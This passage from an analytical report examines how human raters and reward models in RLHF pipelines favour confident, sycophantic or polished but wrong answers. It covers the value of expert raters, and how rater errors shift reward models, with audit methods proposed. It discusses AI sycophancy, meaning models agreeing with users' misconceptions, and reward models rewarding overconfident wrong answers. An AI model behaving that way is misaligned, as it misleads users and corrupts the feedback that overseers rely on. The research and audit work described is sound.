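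| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, found by raters | Factual errors, found by researchers | Inconsistencies, found by raters | Inconsistencies, found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

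Raters missed many errors in every condition. They marked factual errors three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, although the researchers found only half as many in the cautious answers. Complex language, by contrast, barely changed how often raters marked factual errors.

The researchers' percentages come from small samples. They are consistent with 48 to 60 checked answers per condition, so 24.6% is about 14 answers out of 57 and 12.5% is about 6 out of 48. Chance alone would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten. The raters' figures cover roughly 230 to 300 answers per condition, and the difference between 7.1% and 2.2% is too large to be explained by chance. The comparison between assertive answers and those with no special instruction is weaker. The gap between raters and researchers grew from 16 to 22 points, but about two-thirds of the increase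 came from the researchers finding more errors in their small sample.

The "experts" were Hosking and his colleagues, who knew the hypothesis and could often tell from an answer's tone which instruction had produced it. They acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. Examining the assertive answers more critically would have widened the gap. The raters' shortfall also comes partly from pooling. The first experiment combined four people's marks by majority, counting a tie as half an error, and the second had a similar design. If each rater independently noticed 30% of the errors, only about 22% would appear in the pooled marks.

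### Whether tone causes the higher score

Ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, compared with 0.53 for complexity. A model may sound more confident when it has a good answer, so this doesn't show that a confident tone raises the score. The wording of the question probably inflated the correlation too, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and it is hard to find an answer persuasive without also thinking it good.

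The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause, since the researchers chose the tone. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than those with no special instruction, and cautious ones scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and raters penalized refusals most in the first experiment. The researchers excluded refusals when they compared error rates, but they don't mention doing so for the 0.68 correlation.

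The cautious instruction could also change the substance of answers that weren't refusals. One model normally gave a recipe when asked how to make sloe gin. Under the cautious instruction, its answer contained a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin and instructions for making ordinary gin. A rater would be right to give that answer a low score. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people overlook errors in confident text, but only suggestive evidence that they would score the same content higher if it sounded more confident.

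### A penalty for doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) reports no preference for certainty in four public preference datasets. Phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. Expressions of doubt were also more common in rejected texts (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). In direct comparisons of pairs, raters chose doubtful texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones, which suggests that they disliked doubt more than they liked certainty.

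This fits the pattern in Hosking's scores, where the assertive instruction raised scores slightly and the cautious one lowered them more. But Zhou and colleagues only counted phrases in existing data and didn't check whether the doubtful answers were worse. They may have been, since a model may express doubt more often when its answer is wrong. One of the four datasets also has "synthetic" in its name, so some of the labels may not be human.

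In a separate experiment on how people interpret tone, the same team showed 25 participants obscure questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants were willing to rely on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty or a plain opening such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it began with doubt. An auditor who looks only for phrases like "I'm 100% certain" would miss most of the answers that readers take to be confident.

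Reward models' scores follow a similar pattern. Zhou's team gave incomplete replies of this kind to an open reward model trained on the four datasets, and its average score was 4.03 for plain wording, 0.82 for emphatic wording and −1.86 for doubtful wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues made two copies of each answer and added a random confidence score to the end, from 0 to 3 in one copy and from 7 to 10 in the other. The models they tested consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

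That tests tone more cleanly than Hosking's study because nothing else changes, but it involved no human raters. The reward models could have learned the preference from human labels, labels written by other models or text used in training before the preference stage. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely include numerical confidence scores, so the models must have generalised from something else.

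### Agreement with a mistaken user

A wrong answer can appeal to raters by sounding confident. It can also appeal to them by agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and whether the answers matched the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the raters' choices from these features.

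Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative tone predicted choices better than agreement with the user did. All of these results rely on GPT-4's judgement of which answer was more truthful. If GPT-4 and the raters mistook the same false answers for true ones, the regression would understate how often raters chose a falsehood.

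The team also tested people directly, using 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception, and five crowdworkers, without looking anything up, chose between a reply that agreed with it convincingly and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the misconceptions that a language model found harder to recognise as false. These raters weren't the users being flattered, so their mistakes must have come from how convincing the false reply was.

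Sharma and colleagues made the test deliberately hard. They instructed a model to deceive, generated 4,096 replies for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best, so ordinary preference data should contain few errors this persuasive. They also admit that some of the misconceptions may be true. For example, the list includes the claim that clock changes lead to more heart attacks and car crashes, which is at least debatable.

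The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the false reply to the explained correction 45% of the time. Across all misconceptions, it preferred the false reply 95% of the time when the correction was a single unexplained sentence, such as "I don't think that's right." The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a preference for false answers, because the false reply was a full paragraph, which has obvious advantages over one sentence.

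### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work suggests a weaker human preference for agreement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared answers with versions altered to strengthen one feature, such as jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. People preferred the more sycophantic version about 50% of the time, or no preference on average. Language models acting as judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time.

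Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much answers in three human preference datasets agreed with a claim the user had made. The share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more than the rejected one exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset. In all three, the most common result was a tie.

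Much of that preference was harmless, since agreeing with a correct claim is a good answer. It matters more when the user is wrong, and the datasets differ in those cases. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favoured the answer that agreed less. Community Alignment is the newest of the three, but its result doesn't show that raters have improved, because its instructions, prompts and raters also differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such differences affect what people reward.

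Recent evidence on tone comes mostly from reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on four sets of questions, pairing a correct answer that expressed uncertainty with a wrong answer that didn't. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the reward model chose the correct answer less than half the time. The rate ranged from 24% to 78%, so the problem is serious in some models and modest in others. When both answers were wrong, the models chose the uncertain one even less often. On one set of mathematics questions, one model chose it in only 0.7% of pairs.

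None of these recent studies repeats Hosking's test by asking people to find errors in current models' answers written in different tones. A buyer therefore can't use them to judge whether tone misleads raters more or less easily today than in 2023. A reward model's bias is also weak evidence that people share it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models roughly matched people on sycophancy but favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did.

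### Why the surer answer is often right

Raters have some reason to treat an assured tone as a sign of truth. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 64.0% of language models' hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of their unhedged ones. But hedging was a weak warning, because 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

These figures show why ordinary preference data can hide the problem. If the two answers in each pair were drawn independently from this mix, about 11% of pairs would contain an unhedged right answer and a hedged wrong one, and about 4% would contain a hedged right answer and an unhedged wrong one. A rater who knows nothing about the subject and always picks the unhedged answer would be correct in about 72% of these pairs. She would look competent unless the auditor added many more pairs in which only the right answer is hedged.

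People can also make good use of doubt when it is accurate. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked on a shared task with an AI partner that sometimes made mistakes. When the researchers added hedges to every wrong message and no others, people accepted 34% of the wrong messages instead of 59%, and accepted correct ones almost as often as before. When the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty estimates, the changes were not statistically significant. The task was different from preference rating, but the findings suggest that training raters to ignore tone altogether would discard useful information.

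### How much raters differ

No study discussed here measures how the effect of tone varies from rater to rater, or whether it weakens when raters have more time or know more about the subject. The averages can't show whether a few susceptible raters account for most of the effect. The closest evidence is an appendix plot from Sharma's team showing how many pairs each crowdworker judged and how often they chose the true reply. The plot covers convincing falsehoods in general, not tone alone, and the team draws no conclusions from the differences between workers.

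Such a plot is easy to overinterpret, because a score based on few pairs can be far off by chance, and some workers may have seen harder misconceptions than others.

Developers could use their own records to test whether raters prefer confident wrong answers, but outsiders mostly can't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) discusses a related idea, that raters under prolonged emotional strain start to favour replies that simply validate the user. Testing whether that preference grows with exposure would also require proprietary data on individual raters.

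What a buyer should do depends on how many raters prefer confident wrong answers. If only a few do, the vendor can find and retrain them. If certain errors fool nearly everyone, replacing raters won't help, and raters probably need sources and more time to check answers.

### A paired-tone test

An auditor can separate tone from knowledge by writing four answers to each question. For the question about cooked rice, two answers give the correct time of three to four days, and two give a dangerous two weeks. In each pair, one answer is plain, as in "It keeps for three to four days", and the other is hedged, as in "I think it keeps for three to four days, but I'm not certain."

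Each pairing of these answers tests something different. Two correct answers in different tones show whether a rater prefers confident wording. A correct and a wrong answer in the same tone show whether she can tell them apart. A hedged correct answer paired with a confident wrong one shows whether correctness or confidence matters more to her. A confident correct answer paired with a hedged wrong one shows how much a confident tone helps a correct answer.

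The Bradley-Terry model can describe all of these choices if the auditor gives each rater two numbers, k for how well she recognises the truth and t for how strongly a sure tone attracts her. When one answer is correct and the other wrong,

P(picks the correct answer) = σ(k + d·t)

Here d is 1 if the correct answer sounds more confident, 0 if both sound equally confident, and −1 if the wrong answer sounds more confident. When both answers are correct, the rater picks the more confident one with probability σ(t). The table shows four hypothetical raters.

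| Rater | Picks the correct answer when tones match | Picks the surer of two correct answers | Picks a hedged correct answer over a confident wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject well, likes a sure tone | 95% | 73% | 88% |
| Knows it fairly well, likes a sure tone | 80% | 73% | 60% |
| Knows little, is indifferent to tone | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two raters in the middle rows have the same result in the last column, but they need different help. One loses 20 points of accuracy when the wrong answer sounds more confident, while the other loses none but needs more subject knowledge. The rater in the first row likes a confident tone as much as the one below her, but it rarely misleads her because she usually knows the answer. Comparing two correct answers in different tones therefore isn't enough to identify a susceptible rater. Neither choice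 is wrong in that comparison, and a reader may reasonably prefer a plain statement when the fact isn't in doubt.

The most useful figure to report for each rater is the drop in accuracy from pairs with matching tones to pairs in which the wrong answer sounds surer. For the rater in the second row, 20 pairs of each kind would leave a standard error of about 14 points, nearly as large as the drop itself. With 100 of each, the standard error falls to about six points. At a dollar or more per label, those 200 labels cost at least $200 per rater, so an auditor may prefer to test only the people who supply most of the data. If the drops vary between raters by no more than about six points either way, chance could explain the differences, and there is little reason to single anyone out.

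The pairs must be written carefully, because Hosking's hidden instructions changed more than tone. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model express the same answer at several levels of confidence. A person should then check that both versions contain the same facts and that neither is a refusal. Hedges add words, so the auditor should lengthen the unhedged version with neutral text. Otherwise, a preference for short answers could look like a dislike of doubt. Each rater should see a question only once, among ordinary pairs and with the sides shuffled, because anyone who sees the rice question four times will guess what the test is about.

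Two additions would help explain the results. The auditor could let raters look up facts on a random half of the pairs and record how long each rating takes, which would show whether time and sources reduce the effect. After the rating is finished, she could show raters the correct answers and ask whether they stand by their choices, to separate those who were misled from any who prefer confident answers.

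An auditor with only a finished dataset can look for naturally occurring versions of these pairs. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents a toolkit that uses a language model to label personality traits in answers and measures which traits raters reward, and applies it to Chatbot Arena, MultiPref and PRISM. The auditor would also have to establish which answer in each pair was correct, then compare how often raters chose the correct answer when it was hedged and when it wasn't. This is weaker evidence than a planted test, because answers that differ in tone usually differ in other ways too. Results for individual raters would also require rater identifiers and enough of these pairs from each person.

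## Matching raters' expertise to technical prompts

Even a careful rater who isn't swayed by a confident tone will struggle to tell whether an answer is right if she doesn't know the field. When a prompt asks for a drug dose, a proof or a database query, she has to rely on the answer's fluency, length, headings and numbered steps, and apparent effort. Good answers often have these features, so she may do better than chance. But her mistakes will usually favour the more polished answer, and other raters who lack the same knowledge will tend to make the same mistakes.

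### Imitation models that impressed crowdworkers

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. They then had about 70 Mechanical Turk workers compare the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models were no better than before this training, and more imitation data sometimes made them worse.

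One prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE (both are techniques for training a model by trial and error). ChatGPT and the copy each gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The researchers judged ChatGPT's answer mostly correct and the copy's completely inaccurate, but someone who had never heard of either technique would have had little basis for choosing between the answers. The researchers left coding prompts out of the comparison because they thought crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably.

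The 70% figure doesn't measure how often the crowdworkers were wrong, because they and the benchmarks dealt with different questions. A copy could have matched ChatGPT on ordinary requests and still failed the knowledge tests. Expert ratings would have shown whether the crowdworkers were wrong, but no experts judged the same 255 prompts. GPT-4 showed the same trends as the crowdworkers when it acted as a judge, so the copies' style may have misled more than just people without expertise.

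### Google's contract raters

Journalists have reported three times since 2023 that Google's contractors judge answers in fields they don't know. Alba (2023) interviewed six of them for Bloomberg in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. They assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, sometimes with only three minutes per task. Under their guidelines, they had to look for misleading content "based on your current knowledge or quick web search" and did not need to do "a rigorous fact check" to judge helpfulness.

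One example in the instructions concerned evidence a rater could use to determine the right dose of Lisinopril, a high blood pressure drug. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes this more strongly, as a check on Bard's own dosage recommendations. The difference matters because comparing a sentence with a source takes less medical knowledge than judging a dose unaided. A layperson can notice that an answer gives 40 mg where the source gives 10 mg, but is less likely to notice that the source is about a different kind of patient.

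Until late 2024, raters at GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, could skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, new guidance then required them not to skip such prompts, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. One contractor replied that they had thought skipping was meant to give the task to someone better.

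In the most recent account, from September 2025, the Guardian interviewed raters who worked on Google's models. According to Futurism's summary of the story, *AI Grunt Work*, raters with no special expertise had to verify answers on architecture, astrophysics and medical guidance. One rater described pressure to work faster on material that included chemotherapy treatments for bladder cancer.

Google said in 2023 that some of these workers may have been rating tone and presentation, not accuracy. In both 2023 and 2024, it said that the ratings don't directly affect its models' output or its algorithms. It added in 2024 that someone without subject knowledge can still give useful feedback on formatting. That is true if Google keeps such feedback separate from judgements of correctness. If it combines them into one overall preference, a rater who noticed only the formatting could favour a well-formatted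 wrong answer. The reports are good evidence of what raters were told to do, but they don't measure how many bad labels resulted.

### Crowd and expert judgements compared

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, looked at the reasons people give for their choices. They hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, who made 260 judgements on 140 pairs of long answers. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in their field and relevant work experience. The researchers analysed 50 of the experts' written justifications and 50 from crowdworkers on WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project.

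Experts cited factual accuracy 36 times, compared with 20 for crowdworkers, and completeness 12 times, compared with 6. One expert preferred an answer about baldness because it covered environmental as well as hormonal causes, but noted that both answers had missed genetics. Crowdworkers more often cited conciseness or specific detail, which they could judge without knowing the subject. The two groups cited ease of understanding equally often.

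These counts probably exaggerate the difference. The experts' justifications were about three times as long on average, so they had more room to mention accuracy, and the two groups judged different questions. But length can't explain why the crowdworkers mentioned conciseness more often in their shorter comments. The study is decent evidence that non-experts rely more on surface features, but it doesn't show how often this led them to pick the worse answer.

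In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers and trained experts scored the same empathic conversations on 21 qualities. Their agreement was low, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33, and crowdworkers gave higher average scores on 18 of the 21. The researchers suggest that untrained people fall back on simpler emotional cues. Generous scoring alone would do little harm to preference labels, but it would lower kappa, so 0.33 may understate how well crowdworkers could rank two answers.

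*What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports a similar gap in ratings of chatbots' emotional support. Two experts rated 60 answers, with a kappa of 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. Lay raters' agreement with one another, measured with a related but different statistic, was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. Their average score still matched the experts' average moderately well, at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41. Averaging several lay raters' scores may therefore recover some of the experts' judgment, at least in a field where everyone has some experience.

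In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), pooling workers' answers helped less with hard science questions. Individual Prolific workers correctly answered 38.3% of the graduate-level multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond. Taking the most common answer from several workers raised this to 44.3%, while the small language model GPT-5-mini reached 68.2%. Answering a question is usually harder than choosing between two finished answers, so these figures don't translate directly into the accuracy of preference labels. But they suggest that a developer can't make up for raters' lack of knowledge by buying a few more labels from similar raters.

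### Experienced reviewers who missed bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested raters with relevant experience. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data then reviewed the code. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about 50 minutes per review, and could run the code and consult manuals.

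Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. The setup should have made the bugs harder for the models to catch, because the people inserting them had to check that a model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts (though OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly).

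McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the reviewers' poorer results. In order of importance, the reviewers wrote fewer comments, they had gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and the bugs were difficult. Reviewers could decline tasks, but they declined only 4%, usually because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken. They seem rarely to have declined because they didn't know enough.

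OpenAI's team thinks better reviewers surely exist, but it calls the ones in its study a representative sample of the experienced contractors it used in production, so the study is unusually informative about a commercial pipeline. But the code snippets were short and the bugs artificial, so the study doesn't establish how often the same people picked the worse of two answers in ordinary work.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount.

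The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had already flagged, and a reviewer who reads a critique can come to see an error that isn't there. Comparing it with the 6% therefore doesn't show that raters without help miss three-quarters of serious errors. The 6% may itself be too low, since two raters with the same gap in their knowledge will both call the same bad answer flawless.

### Specialist raters in HelpSteer3

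NVIDIA recruited different raters for different subjects when it built *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), the successor to *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons covering general prompts, code, science and other technical subjects (STEM), and 13 languages. STEM raters needed a relevant degree, code raters needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual raters had to be fluent. Three to five raters judged each pair, and they could search the web but not use language models.

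NVIDIA's agreement figures can't show whether expertise improved the labels. Weighted kappa was very high for each of the general, STEM and code groups, between 0.894 and 0.897, so general raters agreed with each other as much as specialists did. NVIDIA also calculated these figures after keeping only the three labels that agreed best on each pair and dropping pairs where even those three differed widely.

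NVIDIA's reward models, trained separately on each group's labels, provide a more useful comparison. The table shows their accuracy on the technical parts of RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks that test whether a model scores the correct answer higher than an incorrect one.

| Labels used for training | Pairs collected | RM-Bench maths | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench maths | JudgeBench coding |
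|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 79.8% | 63.1% | 82.1% | 59.5% |
| STEM | 4,918 | 79.9% | 68.5% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Code | 8,857 | 71.4% | 65.5% | 83.9% | 54.8% |

Specialist labels did not reliably give the best results in their own subject. The STEM model matched the general model on RM-Bench maths with about a quarter as many preference pairs, but did worse on JudgeBench maths. The code model came last on JudgeBench coding. Some of these gaps amount to only a few questions. For example, scores of 75.0% and 82.1% would correspond to 42 and 46 right answers out of 56.

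Wang and colleagues suggest that the code model did poorly because NVIDIA told raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks measure only correctness. The results on the hardest RM-Bench pairs, where the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting, fit this explanation. The code model chose correctly only 52.2% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 67.5% for the general model and 70.1% for the STEM model. Hiring raters who can check code doesn't help much if the reward model still learns from their labels to favour length and presentation.

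Adding the STEM and code labels to the general ones raised overall accuracy from 77.1% to 79.9% on RM-Bench and from 69.7% to 73.7% on JudgeBench. The specialists' expertise could explain the gains, but the combined set also has about 74% more pairs and covers more technical prompts. To separate these effects, NVIDIA would have had to give the same technical prompts to general raters and train another model on their labels.

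### The market for credentialed experts

Developers are spending heavily on experts anyway. Mercor and its competitors supply them with coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists. Bianet reports that Mercor's annualised gross revenue reached roughly $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. Wang and colleagues argue that specialists' labels must still be valuable, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep hiring specialists despite having the strongest language models.

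It is reasonable to infer from the spending that buyers believe experts' preference labels are better, and buyers have private data that may support this belief. But the spending doesn't show that the labels are better, because revenue doesn't measure label quality and experts also write prompts and find errors. The low acceptance rate that Mercor claims depends partly on how many unsuitable people apply. Bianet reports that PhD holders and experienced raters who hadn't won contracts complained on Reddit that they saw no pattern in who won them.

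The person doing the work may also lack the credentials listed on the account, since accounts can be bought. A former manager at Scale AI told Inc. that nobody checked the degrees its clients had asked for. A vendor's statement that 80% of its raters have doctorates may therefore be based only on what applicants wrote on a form.

Better tools can also partly substitute for expertise. In Skywork AI's test, the same raters produced much more useful labels when they had search engines and language models. A buyer comparing experts with generalists should give both groups the same tools, or the buyer may mistake the benefit of a search engine for the benefit of expertise.

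### Limits of expertise

Experts often disagree about which answer is better. In the 2023 study of long answers, Fleiss' kappa among experts was 0.65 in history, 0.52 in biology, 0.50 in physics and 0.40 in economics. Xu, Song and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to experts valuing different qualities, such as completeness or clarity. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two experts agreed only 58% of the time, which is not far above chance, although ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

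*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts isn't always noise either. A developer that hires one expert per pair will get that person's priorities along with their knowledge. If it wants only the knowledge, it can ask a narrower question, such as which answer contains a factual error, and let ordinary users judge which is easier to follow. The 2023 study similarly recommends separate ratings for accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding.

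The Python reviewers' trouble with unfamiliar libraries shows that knowledge of one field may not extend even to a neighbouring one. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) handles this by having four computer scientists sort questions into those within, near or outside their expertise. In another part of the study, five experts judged answers to questions they had written. A developer can learn more about a rater's expertise from either method than from the subject of the rater's degree. A vendor could use the sorting method for every project at little cost, provided that raters don't lose pay by admitting what they don't know.

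Experts also need enough time, because a qualified rater with three minutes may have to judge a long answer by its appearance, just as an unqualified one does. Experts judging long answers in 2023 spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and were paid $3.25 for it, or $6.50 to $13 an hour. OpenAI's code reviewers took about 50 minutes and still missed many bugs. The contractor who complained to Bianet about shortened time limits was a communications specialist who had passed the vendor's interview.

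### Tests, proofs and reference answers

Some technical prompts don't need a preference label. A developer can run a program against tests, compare a calculation with a known answer, or have software check each step of a formal proof. Wang and colleagues note that developers already use such rule-based rewards for mathematics, logical reasoning and competitive programming. These rewards don't depend on whether a rater noticed a mistake or liked the layout.

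An expert may still have to write the reference answer or the tests, but both can be reused for every later model. A preference label applies only to the two answers the rater saw, and it becomes less useful as the model changes. Paying experts to write good reference answers may therefore be a better use of money than paying them to choose between an older model's answers.

Automatic checks cover only what someone thought to check. A program can pass its tests and still be unreadable, and faulty reasoning can produce a correct final number. Many requests, such as those for a story or advice on a difficult conversation, have no reference answer. For HelpSteer3's code labels, tests could have checked whether the code worked, and the engineers could have concentrated on comments and style.

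Reference material can also help the raters who remain. When McAleese and colleagues showed contractors a description of the known bug, the contractors agreed more often about which critique was better. A rater who doesn't know how to dose a drug can use a short note from a pharmacist to compare two answers, as long as the note covers the points the answers raise.

### Which prompts to send to experts

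This example uses invented figures to show the trade-off between cost and accuracy. A developer needs one label for each of 10,000 pairs, of which 3,000 are technical. Generalists cost $2 a label and experts cost $20. Generalists are right on 90% of ordinary pairs and 60% of technical ones, while experts are right on 92% of ordinary pairs and 85% of technical ones.

| Policy | Cost | Correct labels |
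|---|---|---|
| Generalists label everything | $20,000 | 81.0% |
| Experts label 3,100 pairs chosen at random | $75,800 | 83.8% |
| Experts label 80% of technical pairs and, by mistake, 10% of ordinary ones | $75,800 | 87.1% |
| Experts label exactly the technical pairs | $74,000 | 88.5% |
| Experts label everything | $200,000 | 89.9% |

Sending only the technical pairs to experts costs $54,000 more than using generalists for everything and yields 750 more correct labels, at $72 each. Sending the ordinary pairs to experts as well costs another $126,000 and yields 140 more correct labels, at $900 each. In this example, there is a good case for using experts on technical prompts but almost none for also using them on ordinary ones.

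The developer could instead buy nine generalist labels for each technical pair, for a total of $18. If the raters made mistakes independently, the majority would be right 73% of the time, well below the expert's 85%. Real generalists would probably do worse, because they tend to be misled by the same polished answers. If each were right only 45% of the time on some group of pairs, the majority of nine would be right only 38%.

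Tests and reference answers could improve on all of these policies. If they settled half of the technical pairs with 97% accuracy and experts labelled the rest, 90.3% of the labels would be correct, slightly more than if experts labelled everything. The labels would cost $44,000, plus the cost of writing the tests.

The results depend heavily on how well the developer identifies the pairs that need an expert. With 3,100 expert labels, choosing pairs at random gives 83.8% accuracy, while the imperfect sorting in the table gives 87.1%. Sorting by confidence can work much worse in practice. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues combined GPT-5-mini's answers with those of ordinary workers, using confidence scores to decide whose answer to accept on each question. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect sorting could have added almost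 nine points. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to where people could help.

That experiment divided work between people and a model, not between two groups of people, but a generalist's confidence could be misleading in the same way if she doesn't know what she is missing. Sorting prompts by subject is probably safer, because it is easier to recognise that a question is about chemotherapy than to recognise a wrong answer to it. Google's old rule on skipping prompts did some of this sorting. The notes that raters now add could do the same if Google uses them to send those prompts to someone else.

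Before paying expert rates for a whole project, the developer could replace the invented accuracies with measured ones by having generalists and experts label the same 100 technical pairs with known answers. Both groups would use the same tools and the time limits planned for the real work. At the prices above, this would cost $2,200. A gap of 25 points would have a standard error of about six points, so the test would easily detect it. If the experts were right only 70% of the time under a tight deadline, each extra correct label would cost $180 instead of $72, and the developer might do better to give them more time.

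## Estimating what rater errors do to the reward model, and cleaning the data

A developer who knows roughly how many labels are wrong, and whether the errors tend to favor one kind of response, can use the Bradley-Terry formula to get a reasonable estimate of their effect on the reward model. Whether the errors are systematic matters more than how many there are. Developers can still train a usable reward model when one rater in five clicks at random, but a smaller group of raters who are always misled by the same feature can change how the chat model writes.

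### Random clicks shrink the gap

Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. The fitted gap between the two scores is then ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. If 20% of the pool clicks at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82

and the gap falls to ln(0.82/0.18), or 1.52. A still wins. If careful raters choose A with probability p and a share c of the pool clicks at random, the pooled share is

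0.5 + (1 − c) × (p − 0.5)

Random clicking therefore pulls every pair towards 50% but never past it, and the better answer stays ahead unless everyone clicks at random.

Random clickers still increase the number of labels the developer needs. With 20% random clickers, each preference's margin over an even split shrinks to 80%, so detecting a slight preference takes about 1.6 times as many labels (1/0.8²). With 50%, it takes four times as many.

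Random clicks also shrink large gaps more than small ones. The gap falls from 0.41 to 0.32 when careful raters choose A 60% of the time, and from 4.60 to 2.11 when they choose it 99% of the time. If small advantages add up, offsetting one serious fault would take more than eleven of them in the clean data but fewer than seven in the noisy data. A reward model trained on the noisy labels would still rank each pair correctly, but it would penalize dangerous answers too little.

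### A minority that leans one way

Now suppose two answers are equally correct and differ only in tone. Careful raters have no preference and split evenly. The other 30% of the pool are susceptible to an assertive tone and choose the assertive answer 90% of the time. The pooled share is

0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.62

so the assertive answer earns an extra reward of 0.49, although 70% of raters don't care about tone at all.

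The careful raters' labels cancel out, so the susceptible raters decide which answer scores higher, however few they are. If only 5% of raters were susceptible, the assertive answer would win 52% of the time and score 0.08 higher. A small dataset could miss this effect, because it takes about 2,500 comparisons of this kind to distinguish 52% from chance. Large preference datasets could easily contain that many.

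Training then magnifies the lean. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and a number β sets the strength of that penalty. The best trade-off multiplies the starting model's odds of writing one answer instead of another by e^(gap/β). With a gap of 0.49, a model that starts out writing the assertive and plain versions equally often would end up writing the assertive version 62% of the time if β is 1, 73% if β is 0.5, and 99% if β is 0.1. Experiments described below use the two lower values. Real training may stop before it reaches this point, but it pushes in the same direction throughout. Random clicks do much less harm. With β at 0.5, the clickers in the earlier example would reduce the share of A answers from 99% to 95%.

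The result is different when careful raters notice a fault. Suppose the assertive answer is wrong and careful raters reject it 90% of the time. If the other 30% of raters are susceptible and choose it 90% of the time, its share of the choices rises from 10% to only 34%. Its reward is then 0.66 below the other answer's, instead of 2.20 below. It would win only if susceptible raters outnumbered careful ones. The table shows how this threshold falls as careful raters reject the wrong answer less often.

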